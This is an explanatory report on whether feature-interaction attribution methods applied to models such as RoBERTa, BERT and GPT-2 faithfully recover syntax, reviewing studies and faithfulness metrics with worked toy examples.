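After their tests on artificial languages, Jumelet and Zuidema ran a case study of English on RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model closely related to BERT. Most of the methods matched syntax trees better than chance, but the baselines that had worked well on brackets did worse than a vector of zeros. This could mean that the bracket tests were a poor guide to English, or that RoBERTa relies on syntax trees less than expected.

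### Judging acceptability

The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) is a set of English sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable, where the unacceptable ones contain an error of syntax, meaning or word form. Jumelet and Zuidema chose this task because they think a model needs a thorough grasp of grammar to do it well. Their RoBERTa model, fine-tuned on CoLA, reached a Matthews correlation of 69.70 on validation sentences, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement with the labels. Because the model made mistakes, they can't infer from its accuracy that it follows the rules of grammar, although they had argued this for the small networks.

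The experiment excluded sentences in which RoBERTa splits a word into several tokens, because it is unclear how to match the scores of word fragments to a tree of whole words. It also excluded sentences longer than 14 tokens so that SII and STII could be computed exactly. About 60% of the validation sentences remained.

Jumelet and Zuidema used a dependency tree from spaCy, an automatic parser, as the reference structure for each sentence. For every word except the root, they ranked the word's interactions by strength and recorded how high its parent came. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", one of their examples, "sugar" gets a high score if it interacts more strongly with its parent, "mixed", than with the other words. They state their assumption that a word should interact strongly with its parent, and they expect that other interactions matter to the model too.

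These are the Average Relative Ranks (ARR), where 1 means that the parent always ranked first and chance is about 0.5:

| Baseline | Group ablation | SII | STII | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.702 | 0.746 | 0.741 | 0.577 |
| Padding token | 0.757 | 0.668 | 0.708 | 0.516 |
| Words drawn singly | 0.518 | 0.714 | 0.704 | – |
| Words drawn jointly | 0.491 | 0.696 | 0.658 | – |

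The last two rows are interventional baselines, with replacement words drawn from 100,000 sentences in the Google Books corpus.

The best score, 0.757, means the parent ranks about third in a ten-word sentence. The worst, 0.491, means it ranks between fifth and sixth, which is no better than guessing. Jumelet and Zuidema describe the higher scores as evidence of a "strong degree of alignment" with dependency structure, but in their conclusion they claim alignment only "to some degree". The weaker wording fits better, since even the best-scoring method typically ranks about two other words above the parent.

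Group ablation produced both the best and the worst score, depending on the baseline. SII and STII scores varied much less, from 0.658 to 0.746. Neither method came first, but both are better choices for anyone who wants a method that doesn't depend heavily on the baseline.

### The baselines changed places

On the bracket language Dyck-2, group ablation, SII and STII all did worst with the zero vector, better with symbols drawn singly and best with symbols drawn jointly. On CoLA, the order was reversed for all three methods. For example, SII rose from 0.555 with the zero vector to 0.923 with the joint draw on Dyck-2, but fell from 0.746 to 0.696 on CoLA.

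Ten combinations of method and baseline appear in both experiments. Their Dyck-2 and CoLA scores have a rank correlation of −0.55, so the combinations that did better on brackets tended to do worse on English. Ten related combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but a researcher who had chosen the top one on Dyck-2, STII with the joint draw, would have ended up with the one that came seventh on CoLA.

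The experiment did not include the two baselines that had done best on Dyck-2. One swaps bracket shapes, which has no clear equivalent in English, and Jumelet and Zuidema left the other, the observational baseline, for future work. They also left out Archipelago, which puts each word in a single group and so can't easily represent several words that share a parent, and the Hessian, which required too much computation. The reversal therefore doesn't show how the strongest candidates would have done.

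The task may explain why group ablation failed with randomly drawn words. Replacing any two words of "I mixed the sugar into the butter" with random ones usually makes the sentence unacceptable, so the classifier's output falls by about the same amount for every pair, and the ranking is mostly noise. Bracket strings use only four symbols, so randomly replacing two partners has a reasonable chance of producing another matching pair.

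### What else could produce these scores?

Jumelet and Zuidema compared the scores with chance, but not with a simple rule such as "each word interacts most with its nearest neighbours". Parents are often nearby, so this rule can score well without any knowledge of grammar. For "I mixed the sugar into the butter", suppose we rank the other words purely by their distance from the word in question, break ties at random and put the word's entry for itself last. The six parents in the UD tree then have these relative ranks:

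| Word | Parent | Relative rank |
|---|---|---|
| I | mixed | 1.00 |
| the | sugar | 0.92 |
| sugar | mixed | 0.58 |
| into | butter | 0.58 |
| the | butter | 0.92 |
| butter | mixed | 0.33 |

The average is 0.72, or 0.76 with the SUD tree, in which "into" depends on "mixed" and "butter" on "into". A rule that uses only word order therefore comes close to the best average in the study, 0.757. Group ablation with the padding token scored 0.93 on this sentence, well above the distance rule, but Jumelet and Zuidema chose the sentence as an example of a high score. We would need the distance rule's average over all the sentences to know how much of the 0.757 it could explain.

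The example also shows why the comparison needs a second formalism. Switching from UD to SUD changes the distance rule's score by 0.04, even though the sentence and the ranking stay the same. Several differences in the CoLA results are no larger, such as the gap between SII (0.746) and STII (0.741) with the zero vector.

A word's separate effect can also raise its group ablation scores, even in a model with no interactions. Suppose "mixed" contributes the most in such a model, followed by "butter" and "sugar". Under the published formula, "mixed" then ranks first for every other word, which matches the UD tree for the three words that depend on it. The ARR for that tree is 0.89. SII and STII would correctly give every pair in this model a score of zero.

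However, the group-ablation results on Dyck-2 make sense only if the calculation ranked pairs in reverse. If it did the same on CoLA, this additive model would score only 0.11, and strong individual words could not explain the 0.757. Neither the paper nor Jumelet's thesis states the ranking direction. SII and STII don't have this problem, so their scores of around 0.74 are better evidence that real interactions tend to follow the tree.

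It is also unclear what the correct tree is for an unacceptable sentence. Some errors leave the tree intact. In "the dogs barks", "dogs" is plainly the subject of "barks", and a model has to compare the two words to notice the mistake. In "Mary slept the book", a parser will probably make "book" the object of "slept", but "slept" can't take an object. A model might combine the two words strongly because they clash, or it might never connect them. Scoring against the parser's tree would count only the first as a success. CoLA's validation sentences include unacceptable ones, and Jumelet and Zuidema don't mention removing them or reporting them separately.

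### Length and acceptability

Jumelet and Zuidema also found that, for group ablation with the padding token, ARR fell as sentences became longer, with a rank correlation of −0.38. They found this unsurprising, since a longer sentence has more candidates for a word's strongest interaction.

That would explain why the parent ranks *first* less often, but not the correlation with ARR, which already divides each rank by the length of the sentence. Ranking third among fourteen words scores higher than ranking third among seven. Part of the correlation could come from the formula, since even random scores get a slightly higher average ARR in shorter sentences if each word's entry for itself ranks last. Longer sentences may also be harder to parse, or may contain more links that the model doesn't use.

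The other correlation, between ARR and the model's prediction of whether the sentence is acceptable, was 0.14 (p = 0.036). Jumelet and Zuidema reasoned that a high correlation would link the match with syntax to the model's performance, and took the low one to mean that the extracted structure only partly drives the model's understanding of the sentence.

The small correlation is weak evidence for this interpretation. If the p-value comes from an ordinary two-sided test, it implies about 220 sentences and a plausible range of roughly 0.01 to 0.27 for the true correlation. Predicting "acceptable" is also different from being correct. If a model uses syntax to correctly reject an unacceptable sentence, that sentence would lower the correlation. A positive correlation could also arise without any connection to performance, if the parser's trees for unacceptable sentences are less sensible and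 so harder to match.

### Two readings of the same scores

Jumelet and Zuidema offer two explanations for why the English results differed from the formal ones. Either the formal tests did not predict which methods would work on RoBERTa, or they did, and RoBERTa uses dependency structure less than expected.

The SII results show why the data can't be used to decide between these readings. On Dyck-2, SII was much more accurate with the joint draw than with the zero vector. If this is also true for RoBERTa, the joint draw's 0.696 describes the model better, and RoBERTa relies moderately on parent links. The zero vector's 0.746 would then be too high, perhaps because the model reacts oddly to zeros in a way that happens to favour parents. If the zero vector suits RoBERTa better, 0.746 is closer to the truth and the Dyck-2 results were misleading about RoBERTa.

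We would expect the same table under both interpretations. To choose between them, we would have to know how much RoBERTa relies on parent links, and we were using the attribution scores to find that out. On Dyck-2, we could at least make a good guess from the grammar.

Jumelet and Zuidema lean towards one of these explanations when they say that the zero vector's high ARR indicates it is a better neutral value for RoBERTa than it was for the small networks. This follows only if a better match with the tree means a more accurate description of the model, which is in doubt. They are more careful elsewhere, introducing the case study with a warning to "be careful of making strong claims about faithfulness" and presenting it as a way to look for interesting differences between methods.

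Later in the thesis, Jumelet describes the difficulty more generally. If a method finds no evidence that a model has learned some construction, the method may have failed, the model may not have learned it, or fluent English may not require it. The third possibility matters here because a model could judge most CoLA sentences correctly by combining words that a dependency tree doesn't link.

### A later test that controls for distance

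Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, added the missing control for word distance. They estimated STII for pairs of words in Wikipedia text while BERT or GPT-2 predicted another word. BERT fills in a hidden word from the context on both sides, and GPT-2 predicts the next word from the words before it. In both models, nearby words interacted more than distant ones, and pairs interacted more when they were close to the predicted word.

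They therefore compared only pairs with the same two distances and checked whether words closer together in the dependency tree interacted more. For GPT-2, they did in all 15 groups with a statistically significant result. The paper's introduction calls this correlation strong, but it was weak, between −0.05 and −0.09 (negative because interaction falls as distance in the tree grows). BERT had ten significant groups, five with negative correlations and five with positive ones.

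An earlier version of the study, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), reported the opposite contrast, with a stronger relation with syntax in BERT than in GPT-2. That version cut sentences off at 50 tokens instead of 20 and described a different approximation of STII. Either change might have caused the reversal. A claim about which kind of model relies more on syntax should not rest on this measure alone.

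RoBERTa is the same kind of model as BERT, so the 2025 results make it more likely that distance contributed to the CoLA scores. They don't prove it, because judging a whole sentence may require more syntax than guessing one word.

The result for idioms was clearer. In both models, words in a fixed expression interacted more than other pairs of words the same distance apart. The effect was larger for expressions such as "close call", whose meaning can't be worked out from the separate words, than for ones such as "near miss", whose words keep their usual meanings. In "kick the bucket", a model might reasonably combine "kick" with "the". But a dependency tree attaches "the" to "bucket", so a strong interaction between "kick" and "the" would count against the method under ARR.

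BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019 and are much smaller than current language models. The study improves on the CoLA experiment by controlling for distance, but it doesn't show what the same methods would reveal about a much larger model.

### The attribution generalisation problem

Jumelet and Zuidema's two sets of experiments leave open whether a method found faithful on small controlled tasks is also faithful on large language models. They call this the *attribution generalisation problem*. Their case study illustrates the problem but doesn't show that faithfulness fails to generalise. They say it would be premature to conclude that small synthetic tasks can't predict what happens on complex ones, and suggest studying which properties of a task matter.

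The Dyck-2 and CoLA experiments differed in almost every way, and any of these differences could have reversed the order of the baselines. The Dyck-2 networks had one layer with 20 hidden units, processed only four brackets, and were perfectly accurate. CoLA used a pretrained language model with a vocabulary of thousands of words and imperfect accuracy. The replacement symbols came from the network's own training data on Dyck-2 and from books on CoLA.

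Jumelet's thesis proposes making the change more gradual. Jumelet and Zuidema derived a probabilistic grammar from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books. The grammar has about 2.5 million rules, each with a probability, and a vocabulary of 54,497 words and other tokens. They used it to generate 7.5 million sentences and trained language models on them. These sentences are much closer to English than strings of brackets are, but Jumelet and Zuidema know exactly which rules produced them and can calculate the best possible predictions. One could make such a grammar more complex step by step and see where an attribution method starts to fail.

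Jumelet calls combining this setup with feature interactions a natural next step, so the thesis does not report whether the methods from the CoLA study would pass. As in the bracket experiments, knowing the rules that generated the text doesn't guarantee that a model uses them, especially when its predictions are good but not perfect.

At the end of the thesis, Jumelet writes that choosing feature interactions to look for hierarchical structure "may have been suboptimal". When the project began in 2021, attribution methods dominated the field, and research on the internal components of models was just starting. Jumelet suggests that problems of faithfulness may be less severe for methods tied to those components. That is possible, but the small XOR network had tens of thousands of valid interpretations, which suggests that looking inside a model also brings uncertainties.

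## What does agreement with a syntax tree show?

When we score an attribution method against a syntax tree, we test several claims at once. Suppose a method ranks each word's parent above the other words in the sentence. We would expect this result if all of the following are true:

- The method reports the model's interactions correctly.
- The model relies on the structure that the tree describes.
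- The tree is a correct analysis of the sentence.
- When the model relies on the link between two words, they interact more strongly than other pairs.

Only the claim about the method concerns faithfulness, and the score doesn't separate it from the others.

### What high and low scores support

If the score is low, at least one of the claims is probably false, but we can't tell which one from the score. It is easy to overlook that it could be the claim about strong interactions. Jumelet and Zuidema scored only pairs of words, and they note that linguistic structure can also appear in interactions among larger groups. A model can also use grammar to ignore a word. After "the keys to the cabinet", a model that follows the grammar should prefer "are" to "is" whether "cabinet" is singular or plural. If we use "cabinets" as the baseline for "cabinet", then "cabinet" has no effect on this preference,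 so it has no interaction with its parent, "keys". A faithful method would report zero interaction and score poorly as a result.

A high score is what we would expect if all four claims are true, but other explanations can produce it too. How much it tells us about the method depends on what we already know about the model. Suppose we give even odds to the method being faithful and, independently, to the model using the tree. Suppose also that these are the chances of a high score (all the figures are invented):

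| | Faithful method | Unfaithful method |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the tree | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Model doesn't use the tree | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If we know that the model uses the tree, a high score raises the probability that the method is faithful from 50% to 69%, and a low score reduces it to 14%. If we know that the model doesn't use the tree, a high score reduces the probability to 33%, and a low score raises it to 57%. If we don't know whether the model uses the tree, these effects largely cancel, and the probability is 58% after a high score and 43% after a low one. This is why we learned more from the same kind of score on the bracket networks, which we had good reason to think used the grammar, than on RoBERTa.

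### Two trees for "not very good"

We can put exact numbers on the problem by returning to the invented classifier whose input was "not very good". The phrase has two defensible trees. In one, "not" and "very" both modify "good". In the other, "not" modifies "very", and "very" modifies "good". One argument for the second tree is that "not very" can stand alone as an answer to "Was it good?"

To score a method, we rank interactions by their size, ignoring the signs, and leave out each word's entry for itself. Each word then has only two possible partners. It scores 1 if its interaction with its parent is the larger one, 0 if it is the smaller one and 0.5 if they tie. Chance is exactly 0.5. The averages over "not" and "very" are:

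| Method | Both words attached to "good" | "Not" attached to "very" |
|---|---|---|
| STII | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| SII | 0.50 | 0 |
| Group ablation | 0 | 0.50 |

For example, STII gives "not" an interaction of 1.6 with "good" and 0.2 with "very". If "good" is the parent of "not", this counts as a success. "Very" has an interaction of 0.2 with both other words, and this tie counts as half a success, so the average is 0.75. If we attach "not" to "very" instead, the result for "not" counts as a failure, and the average falls to 0.25.

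Changing the tree moved group ablation from last place to first, although the model and all its interactions stayed the same. Including each word's entry for itself, ranked last, would raise all six scores but not change the order of the methods under either tree. Averaging over many sentences would remove chance effects, but treebanks attach words by general rules, so a rule that favours one method could favour it in every sentence of the same type.

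The example also shows how errors can cancel. When the tree attaches "not" to "very", group ablation gets a perfect score for "not" because it ranks that pair highest. The pair ranks highest because "good" keeps its full value when we remove the other two words, not because those two words interact strongly. The score is therefore perfect even though the model doesn't follow the tree and the method doesn't measure interaction. STII measures the interactions correctly and scores 0 for the same word.

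### Words that are close together

As the CoLA example showed, a rule based only on word distance can match a syntax tree well. In the Universal Dependencies (UD) tree for "the dog has chased the cat from the room", four of the eight pairs of neighbouring words are linked, but only four of the other 28 pairs are. If a model only combined neighbouring words, a method that described it faithfully would therefore score well against the tree, and we might wrongly conclude that the model uses syntax.

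Singhvi and colleagues controlled for this by comparing only pairs that are equally far apart in the sentence. The correlations between interaction and distance in the tree were then weak but consistent for GPT-2 and mixed for BERT. The strongest was −0.09, so distance in the tree accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks (0.09² ≈ 0.008).

These small values may understate the effect of syntax within a sentence. Each correlation pools pairs from many sentences, and interactions may vary more from sentence to sentence than between pairs in the same sentence. Average Relative Rank avoids this problem by ranking words within one sentence, but it doesn't control for distance. A better test would compare words within a sentence and also control for distance, for example by measuring how often a word interacts more with its parent than with the word equally far away on its other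 side.

Even this would leave other differences between pairs. In the sentence about the dog, seven pairs of words are two places apart. The UD tree links three of them: "dog" with "chased", "chased" with "cat" and "from" with "room". The other four ("the" with "has", "has" with "the", "the" with "from" and "cat" with "the") are the only ones that contain "the". A model that combined all words except "the" would match the tree perfectly on these pairs without using any syntax. Singhvi and colleagues didn't hold word type or frequency fixed, so part of their GPT-2 result could come from differences like these.

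Their idiom test controls better for frequency. Words that often occur together might interact for that reason alone, but this applies to "near miss" as much as to "close call". The stronger interactions in expressions like "close call" therefore suggest that the models respond to the idiom's meaning and not only to how often its words occur together.

There is also a question about what the study measured. Singhvi and colleagues call their index STII, but the printed formula is

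$$\frac{\lVert \phi(\varnothing) - \phi(A) - \phi(B) + \phi(A,B)\rVert}{\lVert \phi(\varnothing)\rVert}.$$

Here $\phi(\varnothing)$ is the model's output for the whole input, and $\phi(A)$ is its output with token $A$ removed. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and the double bars denote vector length. The formula takes a single second difference with all the other words present, whereas STII averages such differences over every subset of the other words. The paper does define $\phi$ as an average over subsets and reports estimating it by sampling. But under that definition $\phi(\varnothing)$ would be zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

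The simpler index and the full STII can give different scores even for three words. In "not very good", the second differences with the third word present have sizes of 2.0 for "not" and "good", 0.6 for "not" and "very", and 0.2 for "very" and "good". If both modifiers attach to "good", these sizes would score 0.5, while the full STII scores 0.75. The simpler index has one advantage, because it uses inputs that are missing at most two words, so the model is run on fewer unnatural sentences. But we can't assume that the full STII would give the same correlations.

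### Words that go together in meaning

Grammatically linked words are often related in meaning too. We would associate "dog" with "barks" even in a shuffled list. To separate grammar from meaning, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, took English sentences from a UD treebank and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, where possible, with invented words that had suitable endings, in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". The trees stayed the same, but the invented words had no meanings that could help in guessing the links.

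One study trained probes on the internal vectors that the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa produce for ordinary sentences. It then used the probes to recover the syntax trees of both ordinary sentences and Jabberwocky sentences, which are grammatical but contain made-up words. Averaged over the three models, the share of correct links that one type of probe found was 15.4 percentage points lower on the Jabberwocky sentences. On those sentences, the same type of probe with BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a probe that used word vectors with no information about the surrounding words.

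The structural probe lost most of its advantage over simple rules. One such rule linked the positions that were most often linked in training sentences of the same length, regardless of the words. BERT's lead over this rule, measured by the rank correlation between predicted and correct distances, fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 for linking every word to its neighbour.

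Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the usual scores don't isolate syntax, so researchers shouldn't cite them as evidence about syntax. They leave open whether the models lack syntax, since a probe trained on real words may simply perform poorly on invented ones.

Most attribution methods aren't trained on trees, so they can't learn to exploit word meanings the way a probe can. Jumelet and Zuidema hope that feature interactions will reveal linguistic structure more directly than structural probes do. But a high tree score wouldn't show whether a model combines "dog" and "barks" because one is the subject of the other or because they often occur together. Meaning is therefore a confound for the claim that the model uses syntax. It is less of a problem for the claim that the method is faithful, because a faithful method should report the interaction in either case.

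One could run attribution methods on Jabberwocky sentences, which contain invented words, to separate these explanations. But a model may behave erratically on unfamiliar words, just as it may on an unnatural baseline, so a drop in the tree score would have one more possible cause.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also warn that an average can hide failures on a few difficult links when many others are easy. In the sentence about the dog, three of the eight links join "the" to the noun right after it. A method that always ranked the parent first for these three words and guessed for the other five would have an average relative rank of about 0.7, close to several of the CoLA scores. Separate scores for each type of link would show whether this was happening.

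### Trees built from a model's own behaviour

Another approach is to build a tree from the model's behaviour and then compare it with a linguist's tree. Wu, Chen and colleagues did this in *Perturbed Masking* (2020) with BERT, which predicts hidden words. They hid one word and recorded BERT's internal vector for that position, then hid a second word as well and measured how far the vector moved. The distance measures the second word's effect on the prediction of the first. This differs from a feature interaction as this report defines it, but repeating it for every pair of words also produces a table of numbers. An algorithm then finds the tree whose links have the largest total effect.

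One of their examples includes an informal control for distance. In a sentence containing "social media transitions on Capitol Hill", the words "media" and "on" are both next to "transitions", so a model that used only distance should treat them about equally. But the effects between "media" and "transitions" were much larger than those between "on" and "transitions", and "media" is also closer to "transitions" in the syntax tree.

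The results over 1,000 sentences were less clear. Wu and colleagues gave every procedure the correct root and counted how many words had the parent listed in the UD tree:

| Procedure | Correct parents |
|---|---|
| Attach each word to the next word | 35.0% |
| BERT with random, untrained weights | 10.2% |
| BERT, change in vectors, no crossing links | 41.7% |
| BERT, change in probabilities, no crossing links | 34.1% |
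| BERT, change in vectors, crossing links allowed | 33.2% |

The low score for untrained BERT shows that the procedure doesn't produce English trees by itself. But only one of the three versions that used trained BERT beat the rule of attaching each word to the next, and it benefited from a ban on crossing links, which are rare in English. Wu and colleagues used this version for their later comparisons because it matched the trees best. All three versions beat the rule on a separate set of sentences with fewer than ten words. The best version also beat the rule when they ignored the direction of the links, with 52.1% correct against 39.9%.

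Some mismatches were between two reasonable analyses. In "it closed on Sunday", the procedure made "on" the main word of "on Sunday", as Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) would, while UD chooses "Sunday". Wu and colleagues concluded that BERT had learned its own syntax and asked whether it was useful.

They tested this on reviews that mention several features of a product. In "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great", for example, a classifier should give a negative label for the fajitas and a positive one for the salads. The classifier they chose gives more weight to words that are closer to the feature in question. They trained it with several definitions of closeness and averaged the accuracy over five runs:

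| Measure of closeness | Laptop reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in the text | 75.23% | 81.12% |
| Distance in the parser's tree | 76.08% | 80.98% |
| Distance in the tree from BERT | 75.99% | 81.21% |
| Distance in a chain of neighbouring words | 74.39% | 80.82% |

The trees from BERT were about as useful as those from spaCy, the parser that Jumelet and Zuidema also used, which is a good reason not to assume that a tree is worthless because it disagrees with the parser's. But the test hardly distinguishes between trees, since distance in the text was slightly better than the parser's trees for restaurants and less than one percentage point worse for laptops. It also shows only that a *different* network can use these trees, not that BERT uses them for its own predictions.

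Wu and colleagues reported that their reviewers were concerned that the trees from BERT improved so little on simple rules. They replied that a strong match with human syntax was not guaranteed, because the method is meant to find BERT's "natural" syntax. This is reasonable, but it makes the comparison with linguists' trees less informative. If a good match shows that BERT has learned syntax and a poor match shows that it has learned a syntax of its own, neither result can count against the method.

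### When the parse is part of the method

Agreement with a tree is no evidence of faithfulness if the method starts from that tree. *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) first runs a parser to divide the text into phrases. It then estimates Shapley values, treating each phrase as one feature and replacing all its words together. Repeating this at several levels, from single words up to whole sentences, produces a hierarchy of scores.

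If the parser groups "very good" together in "not very good", there are two features, and their Shapley values, calculated from the invented outputs, are −1.2 for "not" and 0.4 for "very good". If it groups "not very" instead, the values are −1.0 for "not very" and 0.2 for "good". Both pairs of values are exact and add up to −0.8, the effect of the whole phrase. Neither pair shows which grouping the model uses, because we chose the grouping before running the model. The strongest interaction in the example is between "not" and "good", but neither grouping can give those two words a joint score without "very".

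The scores can still be faithful. The score of 0.4 is true of the model if we read it as the average effect of adding "very good" to the input. Readers may also find phrases easier to understand than separate words. But it would be a mistake to present the hierarchy as something we discovered with the method.

Mosca and colleagues compared their method, GrammarSHAP, with two methods from the SHAP software package, using film reviews and a small relative of BERT. They judged the explanations by inspecting examples and acknowledge that quantitative tests would have improved the comparison. In their examples, GrammarSHAP picked out both positive and negative phrases in mixed reviews, while one alternative grouped words too coarsely and the other missed phrases whose sentiment opposed the overall label. These results are reasons to find GrammarSHAP's explanations more readable or plausible, but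 they don't show that the phrases correspond to steps in the model's processing.

A method can also build in only part of the agreement. Some interaction methods allow only adjacent words to form a group, which rules out many groupings that a syntax tree would also rule out. The ban on crossing links in *Perturbed Masking* has a similar effect. Researchers can also introduce agreement by trying several baselines and reporting the one that best matches the tree. In each case, they should compare the score with the same procedure's score on an untrained model, or on a model known to ignore word order.

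### Testing a hypothesis about the model

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided labels. This rule also applies to syntax trees, and the reason is clearest when the model makes a mistake. If RoBERTa accepts an ungrammatical sentence because it failed to connect a verb with its subject, a faithful method should report a weak interaction between them, but the tree score would count this as a failure of the method.

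One could reply that a tree can define a hypothesis about the model instead of serving as the correct explanation. An example is "GPT-2 combines words that are close in the UD tree more than other words the same distance apart in the sentence". This hypothesis could be false, and testing it doesn't require anyone to judge whether an explanation looks right. The UD tree doesn't have to be the best analysis of the sentence, because the hypothesis is about the links in that tree. If the SUD tree predicts the interactions better, that is another finding about the model.

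This reply succeeds, but it makes the test about GPT-2 rather than the attribution method. To learn about GPT-2 from its interactions, we need an independent reason to believe that the method measures them correctly. We can't then use the same result as evidence that the method is faithful. The rule against human labels is therefore right for testing attribution methods, but it would be too strict for studying models.

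A hypothesis test also works better if researchers say in advance which result would count against their hypothesis. The study by Singhvi and colleagues shows why. Its earliest version, a 2023 workshop paper called *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, claimed that masked models such as BERT rely more on syntax than models such as GPT-2 do. The 2024 version repeated the claim and cited an earlier study of LSTMs as a reason to expect words close in the tree to interact more. The 2025 version reports the opposite contrast between the two kinds of model and cites the same LSTM study in support. It is right to change a conclusion when the results change, and the latest version should replace the others. But if either result would have fitted the earlier literature, agreement with that literature adds little support.

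The same problem could affect Jumelet and Zuidema's proposal to investigate whether different methods and baselines recover different aspects of linguistic structure. It is plausible that they do, since the methods measure different quantities. But with enough methods, baselines and kinds of structure, some combination will match well by chance. The idea becomes testable if we predict the match in advance, for instance that replacing a singular noun with its plural will reveal subject-verb agreement.

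The speech experiments in the 2025 study provide a good example of a specific prediction. The sound of a vowel depends heavily on the consonants around it, because the mouth is still moving from one position to the next, while consonants are easier to recognise in isolation. Singhvi and colleagues therefore predicted that Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech recognition model, would combine neighbouring moments of sound more strongly where a consonant meets a vowel than where two consonants meet. They also expected more interaction around vowel-like consonants, such as "w", than around consonants that briefly block the air, such as "p". They compared only consecutive moments, so distance was the same throughout.

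The results mostly matched both predictions, although "g" had much stronger interactions than expected. This is better evidence than a match with one of many possible trees, because the predictions came from how people produce speech and covered a range of sounds. But the baseline could also explain the match. Singhvi and colleagues removed sounds by replacing them with silence, and vowels are usually louder than consonants. Silencing a vowel therefore changes the input more, which could increase the measured interaction even if the model doesn't use the consonant to identify the vowel. Repeating the test with a replacement sound as loud as the original would help distinguish these explanations.

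## Can faithfulness be tested without a reference structure?

We can test an attribution without a syntax tree or a planted shortcut by changing the words it scores as important, running the model again and checking whether the output changes as expected from the scores. The result depends heavily on how we change the words, and even a perfect result doesn't show how the model combined them.

### Removing the important words, or everything else

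Erasure tests often use two measures, *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*, which Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trace to a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. Let $R$ be the set of words that an explanation marks as important. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when we remove those words, and sufficiency is the fall when we keep only those words:

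$$\text{comp}(R) = v(\mathbf{x}) - v(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{suff}(R) = v(\mathbf{x}) - v(\mathbf{x}_R).$$

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the model needed the marked words for its prediction, and sufficiency close to zero, because those words alone were enough.

We can calculate both for the invented classifier that read "not very good". Its output was −0.8, where negative numbers mean criticism. To explain why it was critical, we reverse the signs, so the full phrase has a criticism score of 0.8. Suppose an explanation may mark two words:

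| Marked words | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, good | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| not, very | −1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| very, good | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 2.2 |

For the same model and baseline, "not" and "very" are the best explanation by comprehensiveness, and "not" and "good" are the best by sufficiency.

The comprehensiveness of a pair is the same as its group-ablation score. Archipelago scores a pair by $v(\mathbf{x}_R) - v(\varnothing)$, so the pair with the highest Archipelago score always has the lowest sufficiency. If a test on pairs used the method's own baseline and kept the signs, group ablation would therefore get the best score for comprehensiveness and Archipelago the best for sufficiency, whatever the model.

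The same is true of single words. Removing one word at a time and recording the fall in the output gives each word's comprehensiveness, so no other method can pick a single word with a higher score. The advantage is less certain for larger sets. "Not" and "good" have the largest effects when removed one at a time, but removing them together lowers the criticism score by only 0.8, while removing "not" and "very" lowers it by 1.8.

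It is fair for deletion methods to score highest on a test of the effects of deletion. But a gradient method's lower score may show only that gradients measure something else.

### Text with holes in it

Most of these tests run the model on damaged sentences. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, give an example from a film-review classifier, for the words "The beautiful images and solemn words". They ranked the words with Integrated Gradients and removed them from the most important down, either replacing each with a token that stands for an unknown word or deleting it. The classifier's probability of "positive" changed as follows:

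| Word removed at this step | Replaced | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| beautiful | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| images | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| solemn | 0.717 | 0.880 |
| The | 0.860 | 0.942 |
| and | 0.948 | 0.946 |

The comprehensiveness of the top three words is 0.274 if we replace them and 0.111 if we delete them. Removing more words makes the classifier *more* confident that the review is positive. The probability is about 0.95 when only "words", the lowest-ranked of the six, remains. "Words" alone therefore has a sufficiency score of about 0.04, which by that formula means it explains the prediction almost perfectly.

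The classifier apparently tends to predict "positive" when its input is almost empty. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mention a normalised version of sufficiency that compares the result with the output for an empty input. This would show that "words" is a poor explanation, but it doesn't make the model's output for an empty input meaningful.

Another measure avoids choosing the number of words in advance. The *area over the perturbation curve* averages the fall in the output as we remove more and more words:

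$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\bigl[v(\mathbf{x}) - v(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus 1..k})\bigr],$$

where $L$ is the largest number of words removed and $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus 1..k}$ is the input without its $k$ most important words. Measures usually average this over a dataset. For the single sentence above, with $L=5$, it is 0.082 with replacement and 0.040 with deletion. The same ranking of the same words therefore scores twice as high under one kind of removal.

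### Why masking scores mislead across models

Some researchers have applied one attribution method to two models and judged the model with the higher masking score easier to interpret. Crothers and colleagues tested this practice on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four datasets. Their measure, *fidelity*, is one minus the average share of words they had to mask before the predicted label changed. A text whose label never changes contributes zero to fidelity, however good the explanation.

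On Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless, the two classifiers were about equally accurate, with $F_1$ scores of 90.3 for BERT and 90.7 for RoBERTa. But fidelity was 30.4% for BERT and 11.8% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa kept its original label throughout the masking on 86% of the texts, while BERT did so on only 9%.

A model is often right to keep its label when words are blanked out. About 91% of the comments in the validation set were harmless, and blanking out words in a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. Crothers and colleagues point out that the procedure resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone looks for the smallest edit that fools a classifier. Resisting such attacks would therefore lower a model's fidelity score.

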